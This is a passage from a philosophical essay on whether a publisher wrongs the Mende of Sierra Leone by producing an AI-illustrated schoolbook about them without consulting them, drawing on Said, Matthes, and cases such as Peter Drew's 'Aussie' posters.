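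The last objection is that the publisher profits from what it didn't make. Its customers are paying for Mende life as much as for the editing, and the image generator learned from photographs that other people took. The Anishinaabe columnist Niigaan Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. Accuracy doesn't weaken this objection and may strengthen it, since a convincing picture probably draws more on its sources.

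But historians and journalists also earn money from lives they didn't live, and few people think they owe a share to everyone they describe. The photographs are a better basis for a claim because somebody made them, but that claim belongs to the photographers. On Flickr, foreigners had taken far more of the pictures of Sierra Leone than locals had, so if the publisher paid every photographer, most of the money might go to tourists. Paying Mende people would need a different justification, such as fairness between a rich publisher and the people whose lives make its book worth buying. That would be a good reason to share income with them, but not to give them a veto.

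### The case for outsiders

Writers who defend outsiders usually begin by appealing to freedom. When Books in Canada asked authors about the depiction of Native people, the novelist Sandra Birdsell answered that writers must write whatever they choose, and that to put certain points of view off limits is "to agree to censorship". She added that publishers can decline a book and readers can leave it unread. Her answer is persuasive against a law or a blacklist, but it doesn't show that the publisher behaved well, since people are free to discuss a friend's divorce at a dinner party and can still be wrong to do it. Keeshig-Tobias's supporters also had a point about whose freedom was at stake, because a Native author whom no publisher would print had the same right to speak as Birdsell but much less chance to use it.

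Other defenders attack the idea of ownership. Pepinsky (2016), in *Can Culture be Appropriated?*, argues that the charge of appropriation makes sense only if cultures are static and somebody can own them. Gutmann (2026) similarly finds that such complaints rest on a premise of collective ownership. This is a good reply to the claim that the Mende own every description of a Mende wedding, but a weaker one to the arguments about credibility and intimacy, because a person can wrong a couple by repeating their secrets without taking any property. Oh objects that universal rules of free borrowing ignore history and favour the groups with more power to take.

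Outsiders can also say things that members would rather leave out. Initiation into the Sande society has traditionally included female genital cutting, which some Sierra Leonean women defend and others campaign against. A textbook for older pupils ought to mention it. If the publisher needed the society's consent, the book would probably omit the practice, and the women who oppose it would lose support. So always requiring permission from a community's authorities can protect them from criticism by their own people. The publisher can avoid this and still involve Mende people by talking to some of the campaigners as well as to the society.

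Criticism by outsiders can also be bad, and the people it describes may have no chance to reply. Said discusses a 1983 *New York Times Magazine* article by the Peruvian novelist Mario Vargas Llosa about a massacre of journalists in the Andes. In Said's reading, the article assumed that Andean Indians were prone to terrible violence, and it drew on anthropology to give authority to its remarks about ritual and backwardness. Vargas Llosa was a fellow citizen of the people he described, but he wrote from a great social distance, and they had no magazine of similar reach to answer in.

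Many scholars are most attracted to the defence that cultures have no clear borders. An author at Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) worries that critics of appropriation treat cultures as sealed units and give some people unwarranted authority to speak for the rest. *Theories of Culture Revisited*, by the anthropologist Roger Keesing, suggests that the idea of "a culture" as a bounded and timeless whole comes from anthropologists, who projected European assumptions onto other peoples. A critic who insists on pure Mende tradition may therefore be repeating an outsider's view.

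Said, whom critics of colonial portrayal often cite, also wanted readers to see cultures as permeable. He admired Frantz Fanon and Aimé Césaire, two anti-colonial writers from Martinique, for asking their own side to give up fixed ideas of identity. Eze, writing in the journal *Chiedza*, asks whether speaking a language already places a person inside its speakers' culture. By that test, a Mende child who learns English at school is partly inside the publisher's culture. Most of this movement has been from Mende into English-speaking culture, though, in large part because of British rule. Because cultures are permeable, it makes sense to reject the idea of a sealed Mende culture, but that doesn't make the editor any better informed about Mende weddings.

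A harder problem is deciding who counts as a member. Narayan warns that essentialist descriptions of a culture make people with different values and ways of life look alike, and Matthes thinks any test of membership risks doing this. Matthes considers several tests and finds a fault in each. Young proposed a loose list of traits, none of them essential. For Canadians, these might include liking hockey, valuing universal health care and listening to the national broadcaster. That list is harmless, but Matthes says Young's similar list for gay men consisted of stereotypes. If membership depends on what people call themselves, New Age enthusiasts who feel Native can claim to be Native. If it depends on a shared upbringing, the test may exclude adopted children who return to their people as adults.

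Tests of who belongs to a culture can hurt its members. Matthes describes how people inside and outside Native communities have questioned the membership of Adrienne Keene, a scholar with Native American ancestry, because of her skin colour and upbringing. Members whom others judge not authentic enough are then given less credibility than they deserve, a harm that appropriation can also cause.

Matthes proposes spending less effort on identifying outsiders in particular cases and more on the inequalities that make some people less credible. Matthes admits that this has a drawback, since in some cases one can't explain the wrong without calling somebody an outsider. Cameron's first-person books are plausibly such a case. *Cultural Appropriation and Oppression*, a later paper by Matthes, develops the idea that the wrong lies in oppression, whatever form it takes. This explains why hardly anybody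 would be troubled by a reader about English village life from a publisher in Freetown.

People can also judge their own position without judging anyone else's. The editor of the reader knows she isn't Mende without needing a theory of membership. She still has to choose whom to ask, but she can ask several people with different connections to Mende life (a farmer, a teacher, a Londoner with one Mende grandparent) without deciding who is most authentic.

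Consent rules may still let the wrong people decide. Nguyen and Strohl describe a 2015 exhibition at Boston's Museum of Fine Arts where visitors could try on a kimono and pose in front of Claude Monet's painting of his wife wearing one. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had commissioned the kimonos for an earlier version of the show in Japan. A small, multi-ethnic group protested against cultural appropriation, and the museum ended the try-ons. Japanese counter-protesters then came in kimonos to defend the try-ons. Nguyen and Strohl object to outsiders automatically deferring to whoever is most restrictive, because this overrides members of the culture who disagree. They take no position on whether the try-ons should have continued.

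The opposite mistake is to look for a community member who will agree. Said noted that colonial governments wanted a compliant negotiating partner who fit the categories they had set. A publisher that sends its pages only to a community member related to its marketing director can get the same result. The museum and colonial examples both suggest that a publisher should hear from people who disagree with one another before it decides. This takes longer than getting one person's approval but is closer to the purpose of consent.

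The final defence is that fear of error could keep a people from being shown at all. If every picture of the Mende risks a complaint while a picture of a Swiss village doesn't, a cautious publisher will keep printing the Swiss village. Outsiders can also do good by speaking for people who aren't being heard. Philosophy Talk's *Who Made You Spokesperson?* gives the example of the singer Bono, who persuaded the George W. Bush administration to spend heavily on AIDS in Africa when it wasn't listening to the countries concerned. Cameron's supporters make a similar claim for her. BC BookLook's *Fighting for Canadian literature*, a warmly partisan tribute, credits her *Daughters of Copper Woman* (1981), reprinted at least fifteen times, with laying the groundwork for the Indigenous writers who later attacked her.

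Bono's case is stronger than Cameron's, because the US government was making the decision and African patients had few ways to reach it. Native writers in Canada were already writing, and they complained, among other things, that publishers preferred Cameron's version. The defence applies to the London reader only if consulting Mende readers would have prevented the book. Showing the draft to three Mende readers in London might cost a few hundred pounds, a small part of the cost of an editor's months of checking.

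Most of the arguments for letting outsiders represent a culture count against giving its members a veto, but do little to show that outsiders needn't consult them. A publisher can consult Mende readers, print a passage that some of them dislike, and explain why. Only the argument about fear also counts against requiring consultation, and it weakens as consultation gets cheaper.

### Peter Drew's posters

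Australia has had a similar argument about pictures not made by AI. Since 2016 the artist Peter Drew has pasted up posters that show an old photograph of a non-white Australian, taken from government files, above the word "Aussie". Many passers-by like the posters as a celebration of a multicultural country. *An unconsenting medium* (Wong, 2026) criticises Drew for using dead people's faces without first consulting their families, and for giving the community no meaningful say in how the posters circulated or made money.

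Wong also quotes earlier critics, who had a different complaint. Radha Wahyuwidayat wrote that white Australians hand out the label "Aussie" only to non-white people and can take it away again. Reena Gupta argued in 2017 that the posters let white Australians imagine they have the authority to accept others as Australian, while the people in the pictures remain nameless and can't negotiate their own identity. Drew gives names and some biography on social media, but people who pass the posters on the street don't see them. In Alcoff's terms, the critics accuse Drew of speaking for the people in the photographs, whereas with a caption such as "Hawker, 1916" he would only have spoken about them.

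Wong adds that most of the subjects were private people who handed over their pictures for identification, not knowing that anybody could later reuse them without restriction. They can't refuse now, so Wong treats permission from families and communities as an imperfect safeguard. This seems right, but requiring permission for every use would rule out too much. Historians often print photographs of dead private people, and a history of Australian immigration that needed every descendant's agreement would leave out immigrants whose descendants nobody could trace, who were probably the poorest and most isolated. Drew's use is harder to defend than a historian's because he turned a face into a slogan and kept it in public view for a long time. A fair minimum would have been to look for the families before printing, put the person's name on the poster, and take a poster down if a family objected.

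The generated reader avoids one wrong of Drew's posters, because its phone repairer isn't a real person and has no family to consult, unless the model has reproduced a real person's face from its training data. Gupta's complaint still applies, because outsiders have again decided what a people is like and told the public. Unlike a good historical photograph, the generated picture also can't give the reader a real man's name or make his descendants in Freetown proud to find him there.

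### What the machine adds

Several features of generation might make the publisher's conduct worse than that of a traditional publisher who hired an illustrator.

The most obvious difference AI makes is scale. Westerns could already reach millions with a false or one-sided picture of a people, but AI lets one firm describe many peoples far more cheaply. If checking a book carefully with the people it depicts takes three months, one editor can finish about four books a year. Without the checking, the same editor could publish one every day. AI makes drafting almost free but does little to speed up consultation, so a publisher that competes on price has a strong reason to skip it. The argument about credibility, which was weak for a single book, would also be much stronger for a hundred hastily made ones.

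A publisher is responsible for the generated pictures it prints, because it chose to print them and can still apologise, pay compensation or withdraw the book. Critics say that nobody can answer for such pictures. An illustrator who drew every Mende woman barefoot could explain why, and might be ashamed of the reason, but a model has no reasons and the editor can say only that the picture looked right. Matthes draws on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that structural oppression may have no individual oppressor. Old stereotypes often spread this way, through thousands of people who never chose them. Image generation makes this problem more common and gives publishers a new excuse, which critics shouldn't accept.

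A more serious loss is the meeting with the people in the pictures. Edward Curtis had to travel to Montana and sit in the lodge with Little Plume. Such meetings shouldn't be romanticized, since Said describes the classic encounter between anthropologist and native as one between a sovereign European observer and a person of lower status. But Little Plume could still have asked for money, hidden the medicine-bundle or sent Curtis away. Outsiders who needed sitters, hosts and translators had to give them something, if only politeness. A publisher with an image generator needs none of them, so the people it depicts lose the chance to bargain or refuse.

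People depicted cultures they had never visited long before AI. James Frazer wrote *The Golden Bough*, a vast study of the world's myths and rituals, mostly from a desk in Cambridge, and Victorian illustrators drew many places they had never seen. They relied on travellers who had been there. An image model also relies on people who went there, but the publisher never deals with them, and the villagers who let a visitor take a photograph in 2009 had no reason to expect it would help replace the next visitor. The communities' loss of bargaining power is therefore the best candidate for a wrong that AI generation adds, though it is still a difference of degree.

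Instead of consulting Mende people, a publisher might ask a chatbot playing a Mende elder about the draft. Said's criticism of polite academic dialogue applies to such a chatbot. He called the "scrubbed, disinfected interlocutor" a laboratory creation, without the real conflicts that had led people to seek a hearing. A simulated elder could never be angry at not being consulted, and nobody would have authorized it to speak as a Mende person.

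In some respects, generating cultural content with AI does less harm than visiting a community. It doesn't involve paying people to dress up, disturbing funerals or betraying a host's confidence. Price could publish the Saramaka's secrets because they had trusted him with them, whereas a generator can reproduce a secret only if somebody has already put it online. It may then spread the secret much further, though.

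### When the duty to involve members is stronger

How much the publisher owes the Mende depends on what it shows, how it speaks, and what happens to the book. It owes the most when the material is sacred or secret. Before making any picture of the Sande masks, the publisher should have asked people with authority in the society, and accepted a refusal. The society doesn't need to show measurable harm to want its rites kept private, and British ten-year-olds can learn a good deal about the Mende without seeing those rites. The publisher owes much less for a public festival dance that members already show to tourists. The society also shouldn't have the authority to hide an injury, so a page for older pupils on genital cutting needs evidence and accounts from women who have been through it, but not the society's permission.

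A book narrated by a Mende girl should have a Mende author, or state plainly that the girl is invented and who invented her. The publisher could easily drop Jeneba, so keeping her is hard to excuse. If the book makes claims about what the Mende want or believe, the publisher should be able to say who told it so.

The duty to consult a community is stronger when a work reaches many people, because a widely used book can crowd out other accounts. A schoolbook used in thousands of schools may be most pupils' only source on the Mende. A teacher who generates a picture of a Bo market for one lesson, and tells the class how she made it, probably doesn't need to consult anyone in Bo. The duty is also stronger if Mende authors have few chances to publish in Britain, and weaker if the school library holds several of their books.

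Profit affects who should pay for review by members of the culture. A volunteer with a free website can reasonably say that she couldn't afford to pay reviewers, and a note that no member has checked the page may be enough. A publisher with a sales team can't say that, and if Mende readers improve the book, they should get a fee or a share of what it earns. Payment doesn't replace agreement, though, and even a generous royalty would not have made it right to print a secret.

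Finally, the duty is stronger when a mistake is difficult to undo. The publisher can correct a web page quickly, but it can't get thirty thousand paperbacks back from schools or undo the disclosure of a secret. For the ordinary pages about markets and phones, it could reasonably print a few hundred copies, send some to readers in Bo and in south London, and correct the book before selling it nationally. This wouldn't work for the pages about the masks, because even a trial printing would reveal what is meant to stay secret.
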